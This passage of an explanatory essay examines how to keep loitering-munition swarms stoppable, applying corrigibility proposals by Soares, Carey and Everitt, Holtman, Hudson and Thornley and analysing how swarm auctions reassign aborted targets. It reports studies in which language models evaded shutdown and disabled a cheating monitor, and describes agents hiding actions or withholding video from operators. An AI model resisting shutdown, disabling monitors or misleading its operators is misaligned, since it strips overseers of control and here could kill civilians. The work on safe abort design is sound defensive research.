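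A carrier that forwards the order may still run out of fuel before it finishes relaying messages to the munitions. The shutdown utility gives it a reason to stay only after the order arrives, so it had no reason to save fuel beforehand.

### What stoppability may cost

Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their five requirements, one covering subagents and the other requiring the agent to otherwise carry on with its normal task. An agent that maximizes only mission value until an order comes will not give up any of that value for receivers. So the designers have to specify how much time and effort the agent should give up to stay stoppable.

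Soares and colleagues point out that an agent willing to do whatever it takes to stay stoppable could waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it was able to shut down. A carrier might never release a munition, because one more radio test would always make it slightly more certain that the abort worked. Giving up 1 percent of the mission value to be able to stop twenty munitions seems an easy choice, but commanders would probably want to think about it if staying in contact required a second aircraft and halved the number of munitions. A utility-indifferent planner places no value on being able to stop them, however much its commanders do.

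Soares and colleagues say in one sentence that Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids this failure, though it still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs and take bad gambles. They give no proof, and the 2015 Armstrong paper they cite supports the opposite conclusion. Its agent follows one utility until a signal arrives and another afterward, with a correction much like f. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on the first utility until the signal, which for the carrier means choosing 100 over 99 again. He concedes in a footnote that the agent "could create subagents without the value updating component," though he suggests that a small tweak might solve this. The contradiction is puzzling because Armstrong also co-wrote the paper with Soares. A designer should not rely on the unproven claim.

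A note on the Alignment Forum, *indifference utility functions*, gives a version that instead compensates the agent for what it would have expected if somebody had pressed the button but the change of utility had failed. This seems to remove the incentive to manage the news, because a mission that found nothing is still worth nothing if the abort fails. But it could give the carrier a stronger reason to leave the receivers behind. If the munitions hear the operator directly, those with receivers would stop even if the carrier's own change of utility failed, and the mission would be worth nothing. Taking receivers would then score 0.7 × 99 + 0.3 × 0 = 69.3, against 100 for leaving them behind.

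Holtman attributes part of the negative result to the model, in which nothing that happens in the world can change the agent's utility function, so the agent has no need to protect that function. But planning software that looks up a fixed mission score is quite close to this model.

### Simple munitions and the software that sends them

An engineer could object that all this concerns agents far more capable than a loitering munition. A munition runs a fixed program, and a buyer can demand a working abort function in the contract. Holtman writes that an emergency off switch is often enough for a limited system such as a self-driving car. The objection is right about the munition itself. If every munition leaves the factory with a receiver that no other machine can switch off, the carrier cannot choose a version without one.

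But Holtman attaches a condition: nothing under the system's control may damage the switch or stop people from using it. A carrier can put twenty working receivers beyond the operator's reach, and its software needs no concept of an abort to do so. Theorem 5 describes an agent that has only a mission score and expects no order, and this is also a fair description of ordinary planning software whose designers never considered aborts. Such software may have a say in several matters that affect the chain:

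- When to release the munitions. If munitions released ten minutes earlier find more launchers, the planner releases them ten minutes earlier. It gives no weight to what the operator might learn in that time.
- How long to keep radio silence. Transmissions can give away a carrier's position, so silence may help it survive. Munitions that keep listening can still hear an order if the carrier breaks its silence to send one. Munitions that switch off their receivers to save power cannot.
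- Which routes to fly. A side valley that hides a munition from enemy radar may also hide it from the carrier.
- What the group leaders may decide alone. If a leader has to ask the carrier before each attack, losing the link also holds back any new attack. If it may assign targets by itself, the group works faster and copes better with jamming, but its attacks continue without the link. Such a leader is a launching unit with four subunits of its own, so designers have to examine its score as well.

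Which of these choices the software makes, and by what score, will differ from product to product. A buyer should ask the maker.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the usual reasons for expecting AI to resist shutdown depend on many further assumptions about its goals. An agent may prefer to carry on and yet prefer to stop once somebody asks, like Thorstad's dog, which would rather eat something foul from the street but drops it when told. A request also gives the agent information, since people rarely ask for a shutdown without cause. This is a reasonable argument about obeying an order that has arrived, but Thorstad expressly leaves aside whether an agent preserves people's ability to shut it down, which is the harder part for a chain. The carrier chooses its munitions before anybody has asked it to stop, and if it chooses ones without receivers, a later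 order can't reach them even if the carrier is willing to obey.

Thorstad's point about goals does matter for software that can take into account more of what people want than a single mission score captures. An orchestrator that uses a language model to plan missions might keep the munitions stoppable without special instructions, but designers should not count on it. Thorstad describes a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining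 exactly how to comply. None of these models commanded other machines, and nobody was in danger. Still, the results suggest that a planner given only a task may put the task first, and that its designers should explicitly state the requirement to stay stoppable.

Carey and Everitt give a condition that designers can check in planners that choose by score. Utility indifference requires, among other things, that the agent can still obey an order after any early decision that is best for the mission. Even then, their proof covers only orders that have some chance of being sent. For each of the planner's choices, designers can find the option with the highest mission value and check whether an order could still stop every munition afterward. If the planner can pick only routes within radio range of the carrier, its choice of route passes, provided the carrier stays where it is. If it can also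 tell the munitions to switch off their receivers, a small saving in battery power is enough to make it do so, and an abort order could then no longer reach them.

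## Choose an objective that makes the launching unit keep its subunits stoppable

A buyer can forbid the carrier's planning software from switching off the munitions' receivers. But designers are unlikely to manage to write a rule for every decision that could put working receivers beyond the reach of an abort order, so theorists have tried to build a reason for keeping subunits stoppable into the score itself. One test of their designs is the choice that utility indifference got wrong, between munitions without receivers, which make the mission worth 100, and munitions with receivers, which make it worth 99. An abort order can stop only the munitions with receivers.

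### Score each plan once with an abort and once without

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, counts two scores for every plan. One is the mission score if the operator lets the attack continue, and the other is the shutdown score if the operator calls it off. The agent picks the plan with the highest total. Carey and Everitt write the total as

E[Uₙ | do(H = 1)] + E[Uₛ | do(H = 0)].

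As before, H is the human's request, with 1 for "continue" and 0 for "shut down," and the "do" means that nothing the carrier does can change it. The shutdown utility Uₛ is −k if the system or any of its subagents keeps running, and 0 if all of them have stopped.

Without receivers, the carrier scores 100 if the mission continues and −k if the abort order comes, for a total of 100 − k. With receivers, it scores 99 and 0, for a total of 99, so it takes the receivers whenever k is greater than 1. These totals don't depend on the probability of an abort, so even a carrier that is almost certain to finish its mission takes the receivers. It also gains nothing by making an abort less likely, for example by hiding the pictures of the buses.

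Causal indifference also removes the gain from faking an engine fault when the search finds nothing. The first term is the mission's value if the operator lets it continue regardless of what the carrier reports, so a fake fault does not raise it.

Proposition 17 in Carey and Everitt's paper states that, with a suitable k, causal indifference produces a system that meets all three of their conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution. It rests on two assumptions:

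1. Once k is large enough, the best-scoring plans keep the operator vigilant and keep shutdown harmless on average.
2. At least one available plan is obedient, meaning that an order would certainly stop everything.

The second assumption is much weaker than the corresponding one for utility indifference, because it requires only one obedient plan, and the penalty steers the carrier toward that plan. In practice, this means the armory has to stock munitions with receivers. The result also covers orders that have no chance of being sent.

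The proof gives a value of k that is always sufficient. It is twice the best mission score, divided by the smallest chance of a failed stop under any disobedient plan. In the receiver example, that comes to 200, far above the 1 needed. If some plan adds only a 1 percent chance that a stop will fail, the sufficient value rises to 20,000.

Such large penalties cause trouble when radios are imperfect, because no flight can then guarantee that every machine will obey an abort. Suppose again that each of the 21 machines has a 99 percent chance of stopping, independently of the others. At least one fails to stop in about 19 percent of aborts, so the plan with receivers scores 99 − 0.19k. With k at 1,000, that is −91, while staying at home scores 0. The carrier therefore never takes off, and the same is true for any k above about 520.

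A separate penalty for each munition works better. At 50 points each, twenty munitions that each have a 1 percent chance of carrying on lower the plan's expected score by 10 points. The carrier scores 89 with receivers, −900 without them and 0 at home, so it flies with receivers. If one munition can no longer be recalled, the carrier still has a reason to stop the other nineteen, which it would not have under an all-or-nothing penalty.

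Even when the chain can be stopped, a causally indifferent carrier has no reason to tell the operator that something needs stopping. Carey and Everitt describe a case in which an AI system gains slightly by manipulating its operator, who then sometimes fails to ask for a needed shutdown. The system obeys every order it receives after the manipulation, but the operator is still worse off on average than if the system had shut down.

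The carrier could do similar harm by withholding video. If sending video of the road reveals its position and lowers the mission score by one point, the carrier scores 98 for sending it and 99 for keeping radio silence. All twenty munitions can receive an abort order, but the operator never sees the buses, so never sends one. Designers should therefore make reporting a fixed rule, or give it enough weight in the mission score that the carrier scores higher by sending the video.

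Carey and Everitt also propose their own design, which replaces the penalty with a limit. The system picks the highest-scoring plan among those that are obedient and cautious and keep the operator vigilant. They concede that designers who knew the human's values well enough to check vigilance and caution could have the system pursue those values directly, which would make orders much less useful. A mission planner can instead use obedience alone as the limit. With real radios, the limit has to be a number, such as a 99 percent chance of stopping each munition. A commander can understand and set this more easily than a value for k.

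### Penalize any moment at which a stop would go badly

Holtman's simulated car factory shows how an agent can lose the equipment it needs after a stop order. The agent builds ten petrol cars in each time step until people press the button at the end of step 6, then builds electric cars. Without a correction, it lobbies to delay the press, giving up one car each time for a delay of 0.6 of a step. A correction similar to utility indifference ends the lobbying.

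In one simulation, an agent in a car factory will lose its ability to build electric cars at step 10 unless it builds one fewer petrol car at step 3. The uncorrected agent gives up the petrol car because its score includes the time after the button press. The corrected agent doesn't give it up, so it builds petrol cars until the press, builds electric cars until step 10, and then stands idle for the rest of the run, when it could have built ten electric cars in each remaining step.

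Holtman repairs this with an extra term in the normal utility:

g = −10,000 if Vₛ < τ, and 0 otherwise.

Vₛ is the total shutdown score the agent could expect from now on if it pursued only that score. The floor τ is the lowest Vₛ the designers will accept, which is 5 in the simulations. Before the button press, the agent loses 10,000 points in every step in which Vₛ is below τ. After the press, the agent is compensated for an imagined continuation that includes the same penalty, so it cannot escape the penalty by getting the button pressed. With this penalty, the agent gives up the one petrol car and keeps its ability to build electric ones.

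When the agent builds a second petrol car line run by a subagent, the stoppable and the unstoppable version cost the same.

| Agent | Second line it builds | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Stoppable | Yes, to delay the button |
| Full correction | Either one | None |
| Full correction and the extra term | Stoppable | None |
| 90 percent of the correction | Stoppable | A little |

This test is easy because stoppable subunits lose the agent no more points than unstoppable ones, yet the fully corrected agent is still only indifferent between them. In the receiver example, where making the munitions stoppable loses one point, the same agent leaves the receivers behind.

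With the extra term, the carrier takes the receivers. Its shutdown score is 0 with them and −1,000 without. If the designers set the floor at −500, leaving all the receivers behind scores 100 − 10,000 = −9,900, against 99 for taking them. But this floor is too low. Each munition without a receiver lowers the shutdown score by 50 points, so the carrier could leave ten receivers behind, gain half a point for the mission and have a shutdown score of exactly −500, which incurs no penalty.

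To set a better floor, designers need a realistic estimate of how often the receivers fail. If each receiver works 99 percent of the time, the expected shutdown score is −10 when all twenty munitions have one, and −59.5 when one munition has none. A floor between those two numbers makes the carrier equip all twenty. A floor above −10 stops it from launching, because even a fully equipped swarm would score below it.

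The term applies at every moment before the order, so it covers more than the choice of munitions. If the carrier drops behind a ridge and loses contact with the four group leaders, its expected shutdown score falls below the floor, just as if it had left the receivers behind. The same happens if it burns the fuel it would need to relay an abort.

Very large penalties can also be exploited. Holtman discusses this for a similar 10,000-point term, which discourages changes to the agent's reward function. If the penalty is too high, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protection against giant meteorites, and an attacker can extort two cars from it with a threat that is not very credible. An enemy who knew about the carrier's floor could jam its radio for a few seconds whenever it was about to release munitions. Holding back is arguably right when the link is down, but it would give the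 enemy an easy way to stop the attack.

Adding only 90 percent of the correction is simpler because it needs no floor. In the receiver example, the carrier's score after an abort is then −1,000 + 0.9 × 1,100 = −10 without receivers and 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 with them. If the probability of an abort is 0.3, the expected scores are 67 and about 96, so the carrier takes the receivers. But with receivers it scores 99 when there is no abort, so it gains 9.9 points by preventing an order that would otherwise have come.

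Designers could hold back less of the correction, though the method works worst where aborts are rare. In this example, holding back slightly more than a third of 1 percent is enough to make the carrier take the receivers, and the carrier then gains only about a third of a point by preventing an abort. If the probability of an abort were 0.003 instead of 0.3, designers would have to hold back a third of the correction, and the carrier would gain 33 points by preventing an abort.

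Even with the extra term, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button. In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent interrupts production in step 6 to build an improvement that would double its output of petrol cars. People press the button at the end of that step, and the agent never uses the improvement. A carrier with this design might keep releasing munitions even when its software predicted an abort within seconds. Every munition would have a receiver, but some could be in their final dive before the order arrived. The term also protects only what the shutdown score measures.

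### Rank every unstoppable option below every stoppable one

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts from the idea that an agent able to refuse orders for free has no reason to spend anything on preventing them. The design covers any update to an agent's goal and treats a shutdown as one kind of update. It changes an existing goal in four steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse updates.
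2. For each action, estimate the total mission score that the agent could expect if it took the action and refused any update that came.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses the action, whether it refuses updates or accepts them, and add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.
4. Have the agent ignore all later rewards, so that it gains nothing by preserving its goal for the future.

The agent then takes the action that would be best if it could refuse every order, but it accepts orders because accepting earns the bonus. Taking extra steps to disable the shutdown signal only lowers its score.

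Hudson adds two things for agents that create other agents. First, the agent also gets the option to refuse updates on behalf of its subagents, so it loses nothing by making them correctable. Second, Hudson penalizes every action that creates an agent without recursive corrigibility. An agent is recursively corrigible if it accepts correction and creates only recursively corrigible agents. The penalty has to be larger than the difference between the highest and lowest action values, so that the best forbidden action ranks below the worst permitted one.

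Suppose the carrier scores 100 for releasing munitions without receivers, 99 for releasing munitions with receivers, and 0 for staying at home. The scores span 100 points, so a penalty of 101 for releasing munitions without receivers is enough. That option now scores −1, so the carrier releases munitions with receivers, or stays at home if the armory has none.

Theorem 3.6 states that the result is recursively corrigible and loses no performance as long as no update is requested. The theorem applies to any original goal that places no value on which goal the agent has. But Hudson measures performance by the goal after subtracting the penalty, and the receivers still lower the mission score itself by one point.

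The theorem also assumes that designers know which actions create uncorrectable agents. Hudson does not fully define these actions, but suggests that in the short term the list could consist of those that train a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. A carrier does not train anything, but its list seems easy to write because its munitions come from a catalogue and the buyer can have every type tested and certified before it enters the armory.

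A catalogue of certified models would supply only part of the list, because the carrier can still make a certified munition unstoppable through its settings or position. The list has to contain combinations of munition, setting, position and link. One group with two receiver settings, two levels of authority for the leader and 50 possible positions has 200 combinations, which software can easily check before takeoff. If all four groups relay messages for one another, the software may have to check them together, which raises the number to 1.6 billion. Simple relay routes make the list much easier to complete.

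Certification is also limited in principle, because no test can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever ignore a stop order. If a program leaves the receiver alone and someone adds a last line that switches the receiver off, the new program ignores orders only if the old one reaches its end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it reaches its end.

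Engineers can still verify particular programs, especially programs written to be verified. A munition with a fixed program, limited memory and 40 minutes of flight can pass through only finitely many states, and if its abort function is simple enough, a computer can check every state that matters. A munition that accepts new software in flight, or follows plans from a language model, is far harder to certify. The buyer should treat a certificate as void after any change to the software.

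If the list is complete, designers could delete the forbidden actions from the planner's options. Hudson's design is more useful against ways of blocking an order that nobody has listed. In one experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90 percent of the time, unless the agent had first pushed a button that disabled the tile. When the programmers forced the agent to accept every shutdown, it learned to push the button in 62.5 percent of training runs in one version of the world and about 80 percent in another. With the transformation, it pushed the button in 3 percent of runs or none, and accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 percent, about as often as the signal came.

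The same could happen in a chain if the buyer forces every munition to obey an abort order but leaves the carrier's score unchanged. The carrier would then have a reason to keep the order from reaching the munitions.

Hudson ran two other experiments. In a second grid world, an agent picked fruit and could receive an update that made it avoid unripe fruit. With the transformation, it accepted roughly 95 to 98 percent of the updates. The third experiment gave three language models coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off, they did so in 73 percent of cases, and a prompt based on the transformation cut this to 1 percent. That prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor," so the drop may show mainly that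 the models follow instructions. No agent in the three experiments created or directed another, so only the proof supports the recursive version.

A weapons buyer may also object to a design that begins by adding a function for refusing aborts. Designers could perhaps confine that function to the simulator in which the carrier learns what each action is worth. However, Hudson's proofs assume the agent really has the option to refuse.

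### Make the carrier neutral about when the order comes

Shutdown-neutral preferences require neither compensation nor an option to refuse. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) calls the basic condition "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until its shutdown. In practice, an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths chooses between them at random. Trainers can teach this by lowering the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length.

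An agent that chose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown would be useless. But real choices rarely fix the length of a trajectory; they make some lengths more likely and others less. Thornley compares this to a wheel that decides which flavor of ice cream a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavors will not bribe the seller to make one more likely. Likewise, a competent agent with no preference among lengths will not give anything up to change their probabilities, a property Thornley calls neutrality.

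Suppose an agent values only paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and has a 10 percent chance of running for a second step, in which it would make two more. If it resists, it loses the first paperclip but has a 90 percent chance of running for the second step. Resisting yields 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing yields 1.2, so an agent that maximizes the average would resist. The neutral agent compares the options separately for each number of steps it might run. If it runs for one step, allowing shutdown yields one paperclip and resisting yields none. If it runs for two, allowing yields three and resisting yields two. Allowing is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows the shutdown.

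Thornley derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+, for cases where one option is better for a short run and another for a long one. The agent adds up the expected score for each possible run length and ignores how its choice affects the probability of each length. It behaves like a person who is certain that nothing can change the date of their death. Such a person would still make long-term investments but would not spend money trying to live longer.

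#### Whose shutdown counts

When munitions can outlast their carrier, designers have to decide whose shutdown ends the trajectory. Suppose the carrier's own shutdown ends it, and the mission score includes whatever the munitions destroy afterward. If an abort comes early, munitions without receivers carry on and still score 100, while munitions with receivers stop and score perhaps 0. If no abort comes, munitions score 100 without receivers and 99 with them. Leaving out the receivers scores higher in both cases, so the neutral carrier launches its munitions without them. If it is then told to abort, it shuts down without resisting, but its munitions continue the attack.

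Designers could instead define the trajectory as ending when the last of the 21 machines stops. The carrier would then not give up points to keep its munitions attacking for longer. But it doesn't have to give up any to leave the receivers behind, because taking them loses it a point. Thornley's proof that neutral agents do not resist shutdown assumes that for every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is at least as good for every trajectory length and better for at least one. Thornley expects this to hold almost always, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goal. The carrier is an exception because munitions are lighter without receivers.

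A third possibility is to end the trajectory at a signal. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a particular signal. Being hit by a car is then not a shutdown, so a neutral robot still has a reason to avoid it. For a chain, it would be better to end the trajectory when the operator sends the order than when the carrier receives it, because a carrier behind a ridge would not receive it.

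The carrier can then compare two missions in which the operator sends an abort at the same minute, and prefer the one in which the munitions stop. Designers have to add this preference, for example as a penalty of k for munitions that carry on. If the mission score stops counting when the order is sent, and both cases have equal weight, Neutrality+ gives 100 − k without receivers and 99 with them. As under causal indifference, the carrier takes the receivers only if k is greater than 1. Neutrality keeps the carrier from giving up score to avoid the order, but it doesn't make the carrier take the receivers without the penalty.

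#### Would anyone notice an unstoppable subagent?

Thornley concedes that it is hard to ensure that agents always prefer to create shutdownable subagents, but gives two reasons to think the danger is limited.

Making an unstoppable agent is difficult and easy to notice. An artificial agent can copy itself as easily as one copies a long list of numbers, but copies of a neutral agent are also neutral. To make an equally capable agent that isn't neutral, it would probably have to set up a training process, and would then face the problem of getting the new agent to do what it wants. Thornley argues that people could watch for this more easily than for every possible kind of resistance.

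But the carrier's munitions are ready-made and are not copies of the carrier. Releasing them is the mission's purpose, so nobody will take a release as a warning sign. People would instead have to notice a wrong setting or a bad position among twenty ordinary releases.

The other reason is that a neutral agent will not give up value to hide what it is doing. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf. Working openly instead of covertly saves the agent half a unit of value but raises its chance of immediate shutdown from 1 percent to 99 percent. The neutral agent works openly, so people can step in.

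While the carrier is on the ground, the crew would see it leave the receivers behind, and an inspection before takeoff would find the mistake. In the air, the choice that scores best may also be the hardest to notice. Flying behind a ridge, for example, can block abort orders but looks like ordinary evasion. Even if an operator notices at once, shutting down the carrier won't bring back munitions that no longer receive orders. Before each release, a person or program that does not share the planner's score therefore has to check that the munitions can still be stopped.

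Thornley discusses a similar accident, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because the site is convenient. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. This is an argument for giving a swarm's munitions a second route for receiving abort orders.

#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that designs of this kind reduce performance too much. Thornley gives an example of how large the loss can be. An agent that earns money for its user can work for $1 or steal $2, and if it is still running afterward, it earns another $100. It has a 99 percent chance of still running if it works and a 1 percent chance if it steals. Working therefore yields $100 on average, and stealing yields $3. The neutral agent steals anyway, because stealing brings in a dollar more whether or not it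 is shut down.

A neutral carrier could be reckless in the same way. If releasing all twenty munitions at once is slightly better for the mission however long the mission lasts, the carrier will do so, even if this makes the operator almost certain to call off the attack. Hudson also expects such an agent to perform worse, and adds that it treats a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as a certainty.

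Thornley's best reply is that people can correct this kind of recklessness, because the agent lets them shut it down and they can then retrain it to count the harm in its score. For example, an agent that also cares about avoiding illegal actions, so that stealing is worth nothing to it, will work instead of stealing. This reply is convincing for mistakes that people can survive and repair, including most mistakes in a simulator, but much less so for a carrier whose first reckless release may kill somebody. Designers would have to find most of these errors in simulation and keep a limit on releases that the planner cannot override.

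The losses come from different parts of the design. Any design that includes the receivers loses one point in a hundred, whereas the $97 loss in the theft example occurs because the agent ignores how its actions affect the chance of being stopped. An agent that took this into account would work rather than steal, but it might also find it worthwhile to hide the buses.

### Combining the designs

For a planner that chooses from a fixed menu, designers can combine the parts that need the fewest assumptions. They can delete every option known to make a munition unstoppable and set a minimum chance of stopping each remaining munition. Among the permitted plans, causal indifference with a penalty per munition gives the carrier a reason to exceed that minimum. Designers should make reporting to the operator a fixed duty, because neither the minimum nor the penalty rewards it. This approach requires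 honest estimates of how often each link fails, but not a more intelligent carrier.

| Design | What it secures | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal indifference | The carrier takes receivers if k exceeds 1, and gains nothing by changing the chance of an abort | An obedient plan exists, and the best plans keep the operator vigilant and shutdown harmless | Whether the operator learns that an abort is needed; how to set k when radios are imperfect |
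| Holtman's extra term | A minimum standard for stopping at every moment before the order, including fuel and radio links | A shutdown score that covers every machine that matters, and a floor matched to real failure rates | Munitions released just before a predictable abort; enemies who exploit the floor |
| Hudson's recursive transformation | Every forbidden option ranks below every permitted one, and the carrier does not pay to block orders | A known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents, and a free option to refuse orders | How to complete the list; any test with agents that direct other agents |
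| Thornley's POST and Neutrality+ | The carrier does not pay to change when the order comes | Resisting shutdown costs something, and training instills the preferences | Receivers, unless designers add a penalty; reckless releases; whose shutdown ends the trajectory |

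## Keep the other units from working around an abort

Even if the carrier has a sound objective and every munition obeys the orders it receives, the rest of the swarm may still undo an abort. Engineers design swarm software to finish the mission with fewer aircraft, so when one munition turns away from a bus, the software may send another. A second problem develops more slowly, in units that learn from practice flights. If trainers keep stopping some of them, the others may learn habits that make it harder to stop any unit.

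### How a swarm shares out its targets

In the running example, each leader assigns targets to its four followers. Designers who want a group to keep working after it loses its leader can let the munitions divide the targets among themselves. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026), a paper on assigning weapons to targets, gives the usual reason, which is that a central command node is a single point of failure and a communication bottleneck.

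A common way to do this is by auction. The standard method is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), from *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009). A bundle is the ordered list of tasks that one unit plans to do.

1. Each unit calculates how much every task would add to its own score, given the tasks already in its bundle. That number is its bid.
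2. It adds the task with the highest bid to its bundle, provided the bid beats the best one it has heard of. It repeats this until the bundle is full.
3. It exchanges tables with its neighbors. A table shows the current winner and the winning bid for every task. Where two tables differ, the higher bid stands, and a fixed rule settles ties.
4. A unit that finds it has lost a task gives up that task and all those it added later, because their bids assumed that the earlier task was part of the plan. Then it bids again.
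5. The auction ends when the tables stop changing.

Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the scores, the units reach an assignment in which no two hold the same task, even if they start with different information about the situation. A munition can attack only once, so its bundle holds a single attack, while a scout's bundle might hold several stretches of road.

Researchers still build on this algorithm. In the version for satellites in *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026), a unit sends an "update" bid to announce that it wants a task, or a "drop" bid to announce that it no longer does. Each bid contains the unit, the task and the score. An abort has to mean that no unit should do the task, and neither bid means that.

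### What happens to a lost unit's target

If a munition crashed during a plain auction of this type, its winning bid would stay in the other units' tables and keep them away from its target. That would be useful in an abort, but swarm designers consider it a defect and have found several ways to clear the crashed unit's bid.

A swarm can reassign work most quickly when the failing unit reports its own fault. *Market-Based Replanning for Safety-Critical UAV Swarms in Search and Rescue Missions* (Giacomossi, Haglund and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight small drones searching an area of 64 sectors, with each sector going to the drone with the lowest bid. When a drone reports a fault, such as a failing battery, the software immediately auctions all of that drone's sectors again, and the nearest drones usually win them. With one faulty drone, reassignment took 13 seconds on average and the search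 succeeded in 97 percent of 100 runs. With two, it took 18 seconds and the search succeeded in 93 percent. Real radios could make the delays longer.

A crashed drone may not be able to report anything. The design in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) relies on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a drone is still working. If the signal stops for too long, the software removes the drone from the roster and divides its search area among the others.

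Claims can also fade by themselves. In *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims*, Horaira (2026) simulated drones that claim positions in a formation. A claim loses half its strength every half-life unless its owner refreshes it, and after seven half-lives the other drones ignore it. No drone has to announce a loss because, in Horaira's words, "silence itself carries the information." At normal difficulty, the swarm restored its formation in 96 to 100 percent of runs after half of its drones vanished without warning. If an abort order reached half of such a swarm and those drones stopped refreshing their claims, the other half would detect the same silence as if those drones had been lost.

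Takeovers also happen outside simulations. The Decoder reports that Swarmer's combat software automatically passes a failed drone's objectives to the others. In a trial in Oklahoma, Shield AI's Hivemind software redistributed targets between drones in flight without human intervention, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026). Developers count a takeover as a success, so a swarm can do very well in resilience tests because it does what an abort has to prevent.

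### Six munitions and one bus

Suppose six munitions are circling over the valley road, and the swarm has identified four vehicles as missile launchers. Vehicle 3 is actually a bus. A munition's bid for a vehicle is 100 points minus 20 for each kilometer between them.

| Munition | Distance to vehicle 3 | Bid for vehicle 3 | Assignment after the auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 km | 60 | Vehicle 1, with a bid of 92 |
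| B | 1.2 km | 76 | Vehicle 2, with a bid of 90 |
| C | 0.5 km | 90 | Vehicle 3 |
| D | 0.8 km | 84 | Vehicle 4, with a bid of 94 |
| E | 1.5 km | 70 | None |
| F | 3.0 km | 40 | None |

E bids for vehicle 3 but drops out when it receives C's higher bid. It cannot win any other vehicle either, so E and F circle in reserve.

The operator now recognizes the bus and orders C to abort. C turns away and announces that it has dropped vehicle 3. The tables then list vehicle 3 as an open task worth up to 100 points, with no record of why C gave it up. A, B and D already have targets, so only E and F bid, and E wins with 70. If the reassignment takes 13 seconds, as in the simulation by Giacomossi and colleagues, and E flies the 1.5 kilometers at the Switchblade 600's cruising speed, it reaches the bus about 65 seconds after the operator's order.

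If the operator notices in time and aborts E, F takes over. The operator therefore needs three separate orders to protect one bus, and a carrier with munitions still on board could send a fourth attacker.

Even the first order can stop the wrong munition. In *LAEI* (2026), a mothership compares its drones in pairs and swaps their destinations whenever this shortens the total distance by more than a small margin. Suppose munition A is heading for a bus 900 meters away and is 400 meters from a launcher. Munition B is heading for that launcher from 700 meters away and is 500 meters from the bus. Swapping cuts the total from 1,600 meters to 900, so the mothership swaps them. If the operator's display is a few seconds behind, the abort order goes to A, which gives up the launcher, and B hits the bus.

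### Cancel the task and everything delegated from it

The abort order should therefore name the task, as in "Nobody attacks vehicle 3," so that it still applies if munitions swap targets or one takes over another's attack. In either case, "munition C, turn away" would not stop a different munition from attacking the vehicle.

An auction can spread such an order with few changes. Designers can enter the cancellation in the tables as a bid for vehicle 3 that no munition can beat. Each munition then treats the entry like any other higher bid. It records the entry, drops the task if assigned to it, and passes the entry on. The munitions must accept this entry only if it originated with the operator, since an enemy who could forge it could call off every attack.

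The messages that swarms already use to give up tasks are too weak to keep other drones off a cancelled target. In the version of the single-task auction that Lott and Honary (2026) tested in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, a release message clears only the matching out-of-date claim and cannot erase a stronger one. Horaira uses a marker called a tombstone, which keeps old copies of a released claim from coming back. But a tombstone leaves the position free for another drone, whereas a cancellation has to close the target to every drone and stay in force while any munition is still flying.

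Out-of-date information could reopen a cancelled task. *CC-OPI* (2026) uses version numbers that only increase to keep old task information from replacing new information in drone swarms. But version numbers alone would not protect a cancellation, because a scout that has not received it may later report that vehicle 3 has moved, and that newer report could replace the cancellation. The cancellation should stand regardless of later reports until the operator lifts it.

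Any announcement that C has dropped its target should also include the cancellation. E can learn that vehicle 3 is free from another unit's announcement, or infer it when C has been silent for too long. If every announcement includes the cancellation, only C's silence can still mislead E.

One target can lead to several tasks. Before C attacks, the leader may have asked a scout to track vehicle 3 and told F to strike it again if C misses. Cancelling only C's attack leaves F's second strike in place. Each task should therefore record the task it came from, so that it can be traced back to the operator's original order. A cancellation should apply to every sub-task that contributes to the attack, though the scout can still send pictures to the operator. The mission score also has to drop the 100 points for vehicle 3, or the planner will keep searching for another way to earn them.

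Tasks that the swarm creates for itself need particular care. *Intelligent Three Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a search-and-rescue design that distinguishes tasks set by the operator from tasks the swarm discovers in flight. If a scout in an armed swarm loses sight of the bus and finds it again, it may list it as vehicle 9, with a new attack task that the cancellation does not mention. There are two ways to prevent this, and they work better together:

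- The software refuses any attack task that does not come from an operator's order still in force. If the operator cancels "attack launchers on this stretch," no newly discovered vehicle there can become a target.
- A cancellation for a single vehicle also closes the area around it. A bus traveling at 10 meters per second covers 600 meters in a minute, so without updates the closed area needs a radius of at least 600 meters to protect the bus for that minute. Any real launcher inside the area is then safe as well.

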